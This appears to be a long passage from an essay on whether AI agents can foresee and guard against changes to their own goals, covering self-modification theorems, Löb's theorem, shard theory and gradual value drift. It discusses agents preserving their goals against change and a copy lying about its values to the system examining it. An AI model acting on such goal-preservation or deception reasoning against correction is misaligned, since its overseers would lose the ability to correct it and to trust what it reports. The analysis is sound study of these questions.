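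Inaccurate knowledge turned out to be less dangerous. Tětek and colleagues considered perfect optimisers with a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the environment or the wrong discount factor. If γ is 0.9 and the utility function misjudges every situation by up to 0.01, the agent loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ) = 2 × 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.2

out of a possible 10. If its probabilities for the next percept are wrong by up to 0.01, it loses at most

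2 / (1 − γ) − 2 / (1 − γ(1 − ε)) ≈ 1.65

These limits are the same at step 1,000 as at step 1. An agent whose knowledge is almost correct keeps choosing what is best according to that knowledge, and will not select a successor it expects to be worse.

The result does not apply to an agent that knows little about itself, so it offers no reassurance about one. Tětek and colleagues define an agent's knowledge as its utility function, its belief ρ and its discount factor. The belief ρ covers only what the environment will show the agent next, and they assume that it doesn't depend on how the agent has modified itself. The definition leaves out what a new policy will do, because in their model the agent is never wrong about that. An error in the utility function means that the agent's goal differs from what people want, not that the agent misunderstands the goal, which it pursues with perfect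 accuracy.

An agent's errors about itself can accumulate in a way that its errors about the world do not. Suppose the controller takes twenty actions, each with a 4% chance of changing its goal from paperclips to staples, and predicts that all of them are safe. The chance that it still has the paperclip goal at the end is 0.96^20, or about 44%. If it had instead been slightly wrong about the price of wire twenty times, it would have wasted some money each time but kept its goal. After the goal changes, the controller makes every later decision with the wrong goal, and better information about itself will not bring the old one back.

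One can instead treat a poor self-model as a kind of imperfect optimisation, since both lead the agent to choose something worse than the best available action, but the guarantee is then too weak to be useful. A controller that takes 5 clips when it could have had 100 falls short by 95, and a guarantee that its choices are within 95 clips of the best rules out almost nothing.

Tětek and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent might be more careful if it knew its own limits. They leave the question open, since an agent that reasons imperfectly will also be imperfect at judging those limits. A deeper difficulty, which they also mention, is that the agent in their model modifies itself through a special part of each action, so it always knows when it is doing so. A real system is part of the world it acts on, and there may be no clear boundary between changing itself and changing its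 surroundings. For example, an assistant could alter its own goal by sending an email that persuades its operator to retrain it.

### Changing a goal for gain

An agent may also change its goal on purpose because doing so serves its current goal. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström argue that an advanced AI might do this to become better at bargaining, making promises and resisting blackmail. Suppose a rival threatens to destroy the controller's 100 paperclips unless it hands over 40. A controller that wants only paperclips will hand them over, because 60 clips are better than none, and the rival knows this. But if the controller first gives itself a second terminal value of never giving in to threats, and lets the rival inspect its utility function, the rival has nothing to gain by threatening it and the controller keeps all 100.

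The plan depends on the rival understanding the controller's utility function. If the rival misreads it and makes the threat anyway, the controller will refuse the demand and lose everything. If the probability of this is *r*, the controller expects (1 − *r*) × 100 clips, so the new value is worth adopting only if *r* is below 0.4. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström therefore limit their argument to agents whose utility functions others can at least partly observe.

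This doesn't contradict the theorem about realistic agents, because one of the theorem's assumptions fails in the blackmail case. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent's observations depend on its actions in the world and never on how it modifies itself. That is reasonable in a factory where nobody can see the controller's goal. But a rival who reads the utility function before deciding whether to make a threat is responding to the modification itself, so a new goal can improve the controller's prospects even if it does nothing else differently.

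A controller needs more foresight to change its goal for this reason than to refuse a swap. It can refuse the staples knowing only that it would stop making paperclips, but to gain from the new value, it has to predict how that value will affect its conduct in every later negotiation, including those where giving in would have lost few paperclips. If it misjudges this, it may end up defending the new value even when doing so loses the paperclips the value was meant to protect, with no wish to abandon it.

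### Is it irrational to drop a goal?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that even an agent that foresees the loss of its goal has no rational obligation to prevent it. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. Omohundro and Bostrom meant their argument to hold for agents with almost any goal, so they can't claim that some goals are more worth keeping than others and can appeal only to means-rationality.

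An agent violates means-rationality if it has a goal and fails to take the means that the goal requires. According to Southan and colleagues, the controller that lets its goal of making paperclips change never does this, because it fails to make paperclips only after it has lost that goal. They call this the timing problem.

Philosophers disagree about what means-rationality demands in simpler cases too. Suppose a woman wants to get fit and believes she can do so only by exercising, but doesn't intend to exercise. On the wide-scope view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* explains, she can become consistent by deciding to exercise, giving up her goal of getting fit, or giving up her belief that exercise is necessary. A standard objection is that these options are not equally rational, since changing her belief to suit her laziness seems worse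 than the other two. Still, the view allows an agent to satisfy means-rationality by giving up an end, as an agent does when it loses interest in paperclips.

Critics in the online discussion of the timing problem replied that the agent makes the mistake while it still has the goal. In one critic's example, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. When she decides not to press it, she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it never will be. She is refusing a necessary means to a goal she has, which means-rationality forbids.

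Southan and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They agree that it is normally irrational to deprive yourself of the means to your goal, for example by throwing away tonight the ticket for a train you want to catch tomorrow. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because then nobody is left who has the goal and fails to achieve it. The critic answered that Marian is irrational as soon as she passes up a step she knows is necessary, whether or not she is disappointed later. Failure isn't what makes her irrational, since people often fail through bad luck alone.

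The critic has the stronger argument if Marian's goal is that the wall should be blue. A second example from the discussion shows why this condition matters. Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it. On Monday night she considers dropping this goal, knowing that a friend will offer her cake on Tuesday. If she counts the times she will turn down cake, she gets none if she keeps the goal and one if she drops it, so she should keep it. If she counts the times she will fail at a goal she has at that time, she gets none either way. Southan and colleagues count the second way.

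The two ways of counting correspond to different kinds of agent. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, a realistic agent applies its present utility function uₜ to every future step, including those at which it will have another goal. If it swaps its goal for a goal of 5 clips, it counts the 95 missing clips as a loss today, even though it will not want them tomorrow. One participant suggested that Southan and colleagues must have in mind the hedonistic agent, which judges the future by its future goals. One of the three co-authors disagreed, saying that a hedonistic agent changes its goal to get more satisfaction, whereas they claim only that an agent that drops a goal leaves no goal of its own unsatisfied.

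Other participants thought the argument applies only to agents that look no further than the next step. Suppose two actions each produce 10 paperclips, and one of them also changes the agent's goal to making cakes. An agent that counts only the next 10 clips will be indifferent, but one that counts all the clips it will ever make will avoid the change. The co-author replied that the paper claims only that abandoning a goal doesn't by itself make an agent irrational, and doesn't predict what any agent will do. The co-author accepted that keeping a goal is usually a rational way to achieve it.

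That concession leaves most of the argument for goal preservation intact. An agent that chooses actions by how well they serve its present values will decline the staples, whether or not philosophers would call it irrational to accept them. The timing problem does expose a gap in the claim that this holds for almost any intelligent agent, because having a goal doesn't guarantee that an agent will judge its whole future by that goal. One participant thought AI systems probably will, partly because people do and partly because current systems seem to, to some extent. The co-author found this plausible but pointed out that it is a claim about the systems people are likely to build. Omohundro and Bostrom wanted a conclusion that didn't depend on such details.

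People have goals of both kinds. A man who wants to finish a crossword doesn't mind that he may lose interest halfway through, and he won't take precautions against it. But if he wants his sick daughter to recover, he would be appalled by a pill that made him stop caring whether she did. An AI system whose goals were like his interest in the crossword could foresee a change in its terminal values, understand it completely and let it happen.

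## Why an agent cannot fully predict its own future values

The formal models of self-modification assume that an agent knows what each change would do to it. Real agents face four limits on this knowledge. Predicting a learning process can take as much computation as going through it. An agent cannot know in advance what it will discover, and it cannot prove in general that its later reasoning will be sound. Some values may also be hard to understand for anyone who has not lived with them. Some of these limits are much stronger than others, but an agent can partly work around all of them.

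### The cost of simulating oneself

The paperclip controller could find out how learning from ten years of maintenance records will change it by running its learning procedure on them and inspecting the result. If there is no faster way to compute that result, the prediction takes as many steps as the learning itself, so a controller that needs an hour to learn from the records also needs an hour to predict what it will learn.

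A complete simulation of the controller would have to include the simulation that the controller is running. The simulated controller would therefore run its own simulation, which would contain another, and so on. Each copy has to wait for the one inside it to finish, so none of them ever reaches the records.

A second computer solves this problem. The controller can put a copy of itself there, have the copy read the records without simulating anything, and then examine the copy's goals. This roughly doubles the computation needed for learning, which may be acceptable for one batch of records. The controller can't test everything it will learn in the next ten years this way, because the copy would have to deal with customers and breakdowns that don't exist yet. The controller also has to judge the copy's values from outside. A copy that has come to prefer running machines has a reason to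 claim that it still prefers paperclips, because the controller will then read the records and adopt the same new goal.

### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Even with unlimited computing power, no forecaster can be right about every agent that sees its forecasts. The proof is a diagonal argument, the kind Alan Turing used in 1936 to show that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop.

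1. Assume that a forecaster can predict whether any given agent will want paperclips or staples on Friday, and that it is never wrong.
2. Build an agent that sees the forecast about itself on Monday and can change its own goal before Friday.
3. Give the agent a rule. If the forecast is "paperclips", it switches to staples, and if the forecast is "staples", it makes sure that it wants paperclips.
4. Whichever forecast the agent sees, it ends up wanting the other thing.
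5. The forecaster is wrong about this agent, which contradicts the assumption.

Nobody would build such a contrary agent for practical use, but an agent that protects its goal can also make a forecast about itself false. If the controller believes a forecast that an upgrade on Wednesday will make it want staples on Friday, it will cancel the upgrade, and the forecast will turn out false as a result.

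This is less of a problem for foresight than it may seem, because the controller needs to know only what would happen if it accepted the upgrade and doesn't have to predict what it will do. The statement "the upgrade would make you want staples" is still true after the controller declines.

A forecaster can sometimes give an accurate probability even if the warning changes the effect of the action. Suppose the records have an 80% chance of changing an unsuspecting controller's goal, but a warned controller reads them more cautiously, so a forecast of *p* reduces the true probability to 0.8 − 0.5*p*. A forecast of 80% would be wrong, because it would lower the true probability to 40%. But a forecast of about 53% would be right, since 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.53 is also about 0.53.

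### What approximate prediction can do

An agent can often predict some feature of a long computation without running it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) develops a theory of how to do this. It distinguishes empirical uncertainty, such as not knowing how an unseen coin landed, from logical uncertainty, which is not knowing the result of a computation that one could in principle work out. If the records are already on the controller's disk, the controller's uncertainty about how they will affect it is largely logical.

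Their reasoner, called a logical inductor, treats probabilities as prices. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if it is true, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. The reasoner must set its prices so that no trader using an efficient computer program can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount of money. If the prices never reflected some pattern, a trader could exploit it forever, so the prices must eventually reflect it.

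For example, a logical inductor learns that a program only produces outputs in a certain range, and it can rely on this before it has the resources to run the program on a new input. Distant digits of π are harder to predict. If there is no efficient way to guess them, the inductor learns to assign a probability of about 10% to a particular digit being a 7.

Predicting value change could be like either case. The controller might discover that lessons about wire prices never affect its goal, so it can safely take the next one. Or it might discover only that 3 in every 100 batches of records change the goals of systems like it. It could use that rate to decide whether the risk is worth taking, but it couldn't predict whether a particular batch would change its goal.

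Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses resources inefficiently, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with weak bounds on how long that is. Predicting its own values also poses a problem for an agent that predicting digits of π does not. A controller that loses its goal on the third batch will no longer have a reason to use what it learned to protect that goal. The controller would do better to learn from what happened to its copies or to other systems.

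### Discoveries nobody can list in advance

Some of what will shape an agent's values may not be on its disk yet. The philosopher Karl Popper, in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), argued that nobody can predict the course of human history scientifically. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and people can't predict what they will come to know, because predicting a discovery in full would mean already having made it. Popper added that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results.

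The same reasoning applies to an agent whose values depend on what it discovers. Until the agent makes a discovery, it doesn't know what the discovery will be, so it can't use that information to predict how its values will change.

However, Popper's argument allows a good deal of prediction. He accepted that people can predict developments that don't depend on new knowledge. An agent may also know the possible answers to a question without knowing which is correct. A woman waiting for the result of a medical test can think through how she would want to live after either one, and a controller about to compare brass with steel can consider what it would want after each outcome. This fails only when the agent lacks the concepts to state the answer. De Blanc's agent, which defined temperature by the movement of atoms, could not have listed quantum physics among its possible discoveries.

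Knowledge that an agent cannot foresee matters here only if it affects the agent's values. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, raised this issue in an online discussion of AGI, meaning AI with abilities as general as a person's. Someone had suggested that an AGI could modify itself to avoid losing self-control the way dieters do. Salamon was willing to assume great powers of self-modification, but guessed that the AGI would still have to give something up to stay in control. She compared it to a company that hires brilliant young scientists and then has to spend money to stop them disrupting its goals.

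An intelligent system uses computing power on a problem because it expects to make discoveries it can't specifically anticipate. Salamon asked whether it can, with a reasonable amount of effort, anticipate enough about those discoveries to keep them from destabilising its goals. She said she was really not sure, even for a very powerful system. Better tools for editing itself would not be enough, since the agent would still need to know which discoveries to guard against.

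A 2022 essay on whether novel understanding brings novel values gives some reasons to expect that it does. The parts of a mind that use an idea often can't check its results. For example, the controller might learn a new theory of metal fatigue, which its scheduling program then uses to choose which machines to rest. The program can't evaluate metallurgy, so it can't tell whether the choice favors making paperclips or keeping machines in good condition. The controller could check the theory by deriving it again, but that would take a lot of work. New understanding is also useful for goals other than the one it was sought for. Scientists who were curious about radioactivity, for example, made nuclear weapons possible.

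The essay concludes with a dilemma for an agent that gains a large amount of new understanding. Its values shift if it fully absorbs the understanding, but if it keeps the understanding separate, it ends up containing something like a second agent, and the two may conflict.

This is too strong as a general rule. An engineer who learns Kirchhoff's laws, which describe currents in electrical circuits, normally wants the same things afterwards. The essay also considers an agent that avoids the problem by following a new theory's recommendations only when it can describe the consequences unambiguously in its old terms. The controller would rest a machine if the theory predicted that doing so would produce more paperclips, but would ignore any recommendation whose results it couldn't count in paperclips. It would keep its goal but leave some of its new knowledge unused.

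Neither Popper's argument nor the essay includes an estimate of how often discoveries change values. The limit is probably serious for a system that does original science and slight for one that works through familiar material. The maintenance records may contain no new concepts, in which case the danger comes from how the controller learns from them.

### Trusting one's later reasoning

An agent might try to avoid detailed prediction by proving something general about its future self, such as that all its future actions will serve its present goal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) introduces a paper on this approach by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. The paper's title uses the term "Vingean reflection", after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. An agent would gain little from an improved successor whose every move it could predict, so it has to trust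 the successor without knowing what it will do.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had already found an obstacle to such trust in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). Suppose the controller acts only after proving, in a formal system T, that the action will not reduce paperclip production. It wants to build a faster successor with the same goal, rule and T. It knows that the successor will take only actions it has first proved safe. To approve the successor, the controller has to infer "this action is safe" from "T proves that this action is safe" for actions it hasn't seen yet.

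That step looks trivial, but Löb's theorem, published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955, blocks it. According to the theorem, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only when T can already prove φ itself. The derivation is short. Write □φ for "T proves φ". Any consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic meets three conditions:

- If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- T proves that □(φ → ψ) and □φ together imply □ψ.
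- T proves that □φ implies □□φ.

Now assume that T proves □φ → φ.

1. Construct a sentence L that is equivalent to □L → φ. In words, L is "if T proves this sentence, then φ".
2. T proves L → (□L → φ), so by the first two conditions it also proves □L → (□□L → □φ).
3. By the third condition □L implies □□L, so T proves □L → □φ.
4. Together with the assumption, this means that T proves □L → φ.
5. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and by the first condition it proves □L.
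6. From □L and step 4, T proves φ.

Here φ can be any statement, including "1 = 2". A system that proved all its own proofs correct in this way would therefore prove every falsehood. A stronger system can prove that a weaker one's proofs are correct, but each successor has to be weaker than its predecessor, so a controller that started ten levels up could approve only ten generations.

The problem affects more than proof-seeking machines. Most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy use standard logics of knowledge and belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several of these logics become inconsistent when they allow sentences that refer to themselves, and it offers two replacements that avoid the inconsistency. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver points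 out that a machine considering a rewrite of its own code can't affirm that its present reasoning is sound. He suggests, among other things, restricting which parts of its code the machine may rewrite.

However, the Löbian obstacle limits foresight only narrowly. In the example, the controller knows exactly what its successor will want, and lacks only a proof that the successor will reason soundly about how to get it. Few agents need such a proof. Hibbard argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that it would add little, because an agent has to start from assumed probabilities about its observations and the reliability of its memory, and proofs about the outside world that rest on these assumptions are no more reliable than statistical calculations.

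Agents that reason with probabilities avoid the obstacle, as Armstrong observed in 2013, but they still need grounds for trusting themselves. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) looked for them in updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. They prove that an agent that chooses its entire policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, if its results depend only on how it behaves, not on how it thinks. But this agent makes all its decisions in advance, so it has no later reasoning to trust.

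For an agent that decides case by case, Demski and colleagues had to add an assumption, roughly that its separate choices fit together well. They call this "bold and unjustifiable", since it comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good. Their model also specifies exactly which choices each self-modifying action will alter, so the agent always knows what a modification will do.

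### What logical induction recovers

Logical inductors come closer to trusting themselves because, as *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains, they don't expect their future beliefs, on balance, to be wrong in any particular direction. If an inductor learns that it will be at least 90% sure of some theorem next year, it will be about that sure already, even without knowing how next year's proof will go. This is close to the kind of trust that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted.

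A reasoner's trust in its future beliefs has to be slightly imprecise. Consider the sentence "On day 100 I will give this sentence a probability below 0.5". If the reasoner learns that its probability on day 100 will be 0.49, it should now be certain that the sentence is true, so it would be wrong to adopt 0.49 as its current probability. The theorem on self-trust therefore gives the reasoner information about its future beliefs only to limited precision.

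The future self in these results is the same algorithm after more computation, undamaged and with no new purpose. The truth of each statement determines which shares pay out, but no corresponding payout would show whether an agent was right to stop wanting paperclips.

Because an agent can't foresee everything, some recent proposals restrict what can change. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that engineers can prove properties of a system that rewrites itself if every modification must come with a proof. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes an AI agent whose underlying model stays frozen while a small add-on and the surrounding software can change. Each change must pass a statistical test, and all changes share a fixed error budget. With a budget of 5%, for example, the test might allow a 2.5% risk of error on the first change,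 1.25% on the second, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%.

Such gates can make up for some of an agent's lack of foresight, but only for the properties they test. A gate that measured output per hour would let through an upgrade that left the controller wanting staples, as long as the machines still ran fast during the test.

### Rules for beliefs but not for values

Beliefs and values differ in how a foreseen change bears on the present. In *Belief and the Will* (1984), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called Reflection. In symbols,

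P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r

where P₀ is the agent's probability now, P₁ is its probability at some later time and A is any statement. If you learn that tomorrow you will be 80% confident of rain at the weekend, you should be 80% confident now. It follows that your present probability must equal the average of the probabilities you might have later, weighted by how likely you are to have them. If tomorrow's figure will be either 0.9 or 0.3 and each is equally likely, today's must be 0.6.

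The same averaging rule applies to evidence. Before running a test, an agent can expect the result to change its mind, but it can't expect the result to raise its confidence on average. If it did, it should already be more confident. Yudkowsky calls this rule "conservation of expected evidence".

Van Fraassen defended Reflection with a betting argument. Suppose you are 60% sure that a horse will win, but know that you will be only 40% sure tomorrow. A bookmaker sells you a ticket today for 60 cents that pays $1 if the horse wins, then buys it back tomorrow for 40 cents. You lose 20 cents whether or not the horse wins. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) objects that the general version of this argument relies on dubious assumptions of infallibility. Without them, an agent can violate Reflection without facing a sure loss, as long as its probabilities are consistent and it updates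 them on its evidence in the standard way.

The principle also has direct counterexamples. The philosopher David Christensen (1991) imagined a drug that makes people confident they can fly. If you expect to take it tomorrow, you should expect to be confident tomorrow that you can fly, but this gives you no reason to believe it today. Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, describes the principle as treating your future self as an expert, and nobody should treat a drugged future self that way. Van Fraassen (1995) compared such cases to Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would impair his judgement, and defended a more general version of the principle without the betting argument.

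Reflection works well for an agent that expects only to learn true things and to update on them correctly. When it fails, the agent expects its later beliefs to be worse by a standard it already accepts. For example, it might expect to believe that people can fly, which it now considers false.

An agent that foresees its beliefs moving in some direction should move them at once, which leaves only the changes it couldn't foresee. No such rule applies to values. If the controller thinks it equally likely that tomorrow it will want only paperclips or only staples, nothing in probability or utility theory requires it to want half of each today. In the same way, learning that a pill would make him want to kill people gives Gandhi no reason to want to kill people even a little now. An agent's values can drift steadily in one direction for years, and its present values need not be incoherent even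 if it forecasts the whole drift.

Someone who believes in moral facts might have reason to adopt a moral view now because she expects to hold it later. If a student expects an ethics course to convince her that eating meat is wrong, and she trusts the course to improve her judgement, she already has some reason to think it is wrong. She is deferring to her future self about what is true. A controller whose goal is to make paperclips doesn't treat that goal as one everyone ought to have, so it has no such reason to defer to a future version of itself whose goal is to make staples.

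The averaging rule does apply to the controller's beliefs about its future values. Suppose the controller thinks an upgrade has a 10% chance of changing its goal, and it can first try the upgrade on a copy of itself. If the trial has a 20% chance of raising that estimate to 42% and an 80% chance of lowering it to 2%, the average is still 0.2 × 0.42 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.10. The controller can't expect the trial to make the upgrade look safer on average, but the trial is still useful because the controller may decline the upgrade at 42% and accept it at 2%.

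### Values that only experience reveals

The last limit comes from experiences that teach people things they could not have learned otherwise, which the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses in *Transformative Experience* (2014). For example, someone who has never eaten durian fruit can't know what it tastes like until she tries it. Some of these experiences also change what a person cares about. Paul's examples include having a first child and the imaginary case of becoming a vampire.

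Paul argues that choices such as whether to become a vampire don't fit the usual picture of rational decision. In that picture, people judge how much they would value each outcome, which depends partly on what it would be like. They can't know that until they experience it, and the experience may also change the preferences they would judge it by. The new vampires all say they love their lives, but they are judging by the tastes they have as vampires. Paul suggests that people can instead choose such an experience to find out who they will become.

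Richard Pettigrew replies in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that a person who doesn't know what she will value can still assign probabilities to the possibilities. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to have a child, and that of 100 parents who were like her beforehand, 80 now value their lives at 90 and 20 at 20. She can expect her future self to value parenthood at

0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 20 = 76

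Pettigrew then has her combine the values of her different selves in a weighted average. Suppose parenthood is worth 30 by her present values, and life without children is worth 60 to all her selves. If she gives her present and future selves equal weight, parenthood scores 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 76 = 53, and she should remain childless. If she gives her future self three-quarters of the weight, it scores 64.5, and she should have the child. Her choice therefore depends on the weights as well as the probabilities. The calculation also assumes that values can be compared between selves.

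An agent that protects its goal has an easier task than the woman, because it judges its whole future by its present values. It only has to predict that a controller that wanted staples would stop making paperclips, not how satisfying that controller would find staples. Paul's argument therefore only weakly limits this kind of foresight, but it is a serious problem for an agent that wants to give its future values some weight.

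Pettigrew's reply requires information that an agent may lack. The woman can describe the values she might come to have, but an agent facing a discovery outside its present concepts can't list the possibilities. She can also learn from other parents, although people often misjudge their own values. The first controller of its kind has no such group, unless it can learn from copies of itself. Above all, she knows that having a child might change what she values. A controller that treats the maintenance records only as information about machines will not estimate how likely they are to change its goal.

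## How learning can change values unnoticed

Studying maintenance records could change what the controller wants, even though the records contain only information about machines, if the controller learns from reward. A system that learns this way receives a signal when things go well, and becomes more likely to repeat the thoughts and actions that came before the signal. Credit assignment is the part of learning that determines which of those thoughts and actions to strengthen. Suppose the factory's owners reward the controller whenever a week passes without a breakdown. If it is usually thinking about smooth-running machines when the reward arrives, and seldom about paperclips, its concern for the machines will grow.

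### How reward builds values

The AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed this idea into shard theory, an account of human values. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes how a shard might form. In its example, someone tells a joke, a friend smiles, and the smile triggers a reward in the joke-teller's brain. Credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as the decision to meet the friend, and these become a lasting influence in favor of friendship.

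Credit assignment can strengthen behavior that did nothing to produce the reward. In *Shard Theory*, David Udell (2022) imagines a baby who gets a lollipop into his mouth. One simple rule would strengthen every computation that ran in the last 30 seconds but wasn't running just before then. Reaching for the lollipop's red disc becomes more likely, but so does a kick that happened at the same time. The kick seldom leads to sugar again, so it never becomes more than a tic, while anything that regularly precedes sugar gets stronger. The baby ends up with many values, each a rough stand-in for whatever produced the reward.

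Adults make similar mistakes. Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI systems modelled on the brain might acquire motives, thinks the brain roughly attributes a feeling to whatever thought is active at the time. He retells the story of a woman who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and thought she had found true love, until she discovered that evening that she was coming down with flu. One of his readers had a brother who liked mushrooms until he ate some before a drive along winding mountain roads. He got carsick and hated mushrooms afterwards, which he could not have predicted from anything he knew about mushrooms.

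Turner defines value drift as a substantial change, caused by rewards, in the relative influence of the shards that are active in everyday situations. Cocaine is a simple example, since one very large reward can create a strong shard that is active in almost every situation. His definition also covers changes a person would welcome, such as becoming calmer through anger management, so it is broader than a definition limited to changes the agent neither chose nor would have approved.

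Udell treats each shard as roughly one term in a utility function:

U = w₁ × v₁ + w₂ × v₂ + …

Each *v* measures one thing the agent cares about, and each *w* is the weight the agent gives that thing. If the weight on running machines doubles and the weight on paperclips stays the same, some preferences can reverse, which is a change in terminal values. The sum is an idealisation, since a man who alternates between binge drinking and carefully avoiding bars doesn't act on any single set of weights.

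### Alice and Rick

In Turner's longer example, Alice, an atheist, starts dating Rick, who is religious. She converts, although she would have rejected any open plan to change her religion for his sake. Turner explains it as follows:

1. Time with Rick is rewarding, so Alice acquires shards that favor making Rick happy and having him like her.
2. Her world-model, meaning her beliefs about how the world works, predicts that converting would achieve both.
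3. Her other values would oppose a plan to convert just to please him. Her self-model predicts this, so she never openly considers the plan.
4. Instead, she thinks of reasons to go to church with him. It would be respectful, church is interesting, they would have more time together, and she can leave if she notices that it is persuading her.
5. She goes and enjoys it. The rewards strengthen religious thoughts and habits until she has a religion shard, and at this point her values have changed.
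6. She converts, and Rick is happier and likes her more.

Alice can't predict whether the visits will persuade her, so she plans to leave if she notices it happening. But her wish to leave depends on the values that the visits are changing, so by the time she notices, she may be glad to stay.

A reader objected that shards can't hide plans from one another. As he understood the theory, all shards respond to a single world-model. If that model predicts that going to church out of respect will end in conversion, the prediction should trigger Alice's atheism as strongly as an open plan to convert would. Turner's best guess was that some planning is unconscious, so a prediction can affect some shards without reaching the others, but he said he was confused about how this would work in detail. Udell's version of the theory leaves room for this, because it allows that shards may share only some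 of the machinery they use to recognise things.

Another reader proposed an account without a hidden plan, in which Alice only thinks of fragments. Converting puts her off, and she has mixed feelings about going to church. But she likes the thought of sitting close to Rick and of him being pleased that she came. She can also picture herself in the pew thinking that it is all wrong, which suits her atheism. She combines the fragments that her values allow and decides to go. The rewards then strengthen every part of the experience, including being in church. Turner replied that this didn't sound quite right to him, but he didn't say why.

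If Turner is right, part of Alice's mind had already predicted her conversion, and a more honest look at her motives might have revealed it. But if the reader is right, she had made no such prediction, and she would have found only affection for Rick and some curiosity about church. To foresee the change, she would have had to work out how a year of Sunday services would affect someone like her. Both accounts describe an invented couple, and field studies of converts are better evidence of how people change faith. But the reader's account is simpler because it involves no hidden plan, and it still explains everything in the story.

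### Liking something not yet imagined

Byrnes points out that people can like or dislike only what they have a concept of. A woman might love a certain pattern of sounds if she heard it, but if she has never conceived of it, she can't want it, plan to hear it or foresee that she will love it.

A reader asked whether a person might in some sense already like a thing she hasn't yet encountered, just as someone fond of two species of cat would presumably like a third she had never heard of. Byrnes replied that people don't use the word "like" this way. A woman asked whether she already liked her boyfriend a year before she knew he existed would probably say no.

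The cat lover can still expect to like most new cats, and a controller that has grown attached to three kinds of machine can expect to grow attached to a fourth. But until it has some idea of the new machine, it can't work out whether the attachment will compete with making paperclips. It may also have little time to work this out afterwards, because a single lesson can supply both the new concept and the reward that makes the controller care about it.

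### The law school problem

Sometimes people do foresee how rewards will change their values. Udell describes someone with an offer from a top law school. A career in prestigious corporate law would pay for many things she wants, but she dislikes her own egoistic streak and expects the school to make it worse, so she declines. This case gave the law school problem of value drift its name. Similarly, people who know how rewarding heroin is avoid it because they foresee what it would do to their other values.

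Udell thinks the standard picture of an agent with a fixed utility function makes her refusal mysterious. A critic replied that it doesn't, since an agent of almost any design has a reason to preserve its utility function. The critic is right. This is the ordinary argument for goal preservation, so the example doesn't favor shard theory over its rivals. In both cases the person also has a warning, because law school and heroin have reputations based on what happened to many earlier people. A person can learn from such a reputation that a choice may change their values, just as Gandhi can learn it from the label on his pill.

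The Practice's *Drifting Law Students* (2018) reports on a five-year study of 66 students at an elite law school. In their first year, 18 of them said they wanted their first job to be in public-interest law, but by the second year they had taken internships at large firms and planned to start their careers there. Few of them seem to have changed their values. They said they had applied hastily and tentatively, because it was easy and they didn't want to close off an option they knew little about. Nearly all still had moral reservations about the work and said they would do it only for a while.

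The students' caution resembles Alice's, since each step seemed harmless and reversible. Some suspected that they were changing. In interviews they repeatedly had to explain why they wanted to work for a corporate firm, and they worried that they had started to believe their own answers. One who said he was "kind of lying" about his interest in commercial litigation wondered whether he had come to believe it, and thought he might end up a partner in ten years. He continued with the interviews anyway. The study can't show whether he was right to worry, because it stopped following the students before they had spent years in the firms.

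### A thousand small updates

A change can also be too small to notice at each step and still be large in total. Suppose the controller's concern for paperclips starts with a weight of 1, and each of 1,000 updates reduces that weight by 0.2%. What remains is

0.998^1000 ≈ 0.135

so the controller has lost about 86.5% of its concern for paperclips. If it has an alarm that sounds whenever an update reduces the weight by 1% or more, the alarm never sounds.

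The controller's behavior may not reveal the loss either. Suppose it also values each hour of running a machine at 0.5, and this weight never changes. Running a machine empty for an hour uses electricity that could have made 2 paperclips. At the start, those paperclips are worth 2 to the controller, so it switches idle machines off. Once the weight *w* on paperclips falls below 0.25, 2 paperclips are worth less than 0.5, and the controller will prefer to run the machines empty. This happens at update 693. Until then, it treats idle machines exactly as it did at the start. Update 693 is no larger than the others, so an engineer who looked there for the cause would find nothing unusual.

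An alarm that compared each new weight with the original would do much better. If it were set at a total loss of 1%, it would sound at the sixth update. But the controller would need an accurate record of its original weights and a way to measure its present ones, and a system whose values are spread over millions of internal numbers may have neither. If the controller's measurements were so rough that it had to set the alarm at 10% to avoid constant false warnings, the alarm would not sound until update 53.

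The example assumes that every update changes the weight in the same direction. If each update were equally likely to raise or lower the weight by 0.2%, the changes would mostly cancel out, and 1,000 of them would typically move the weight by only about 6%. The danger comes from a steady bias, such as owners who always reward running machines and never look at the paperclips. An agent that knows about the bias can predict the trend even if it can't predict any single update.

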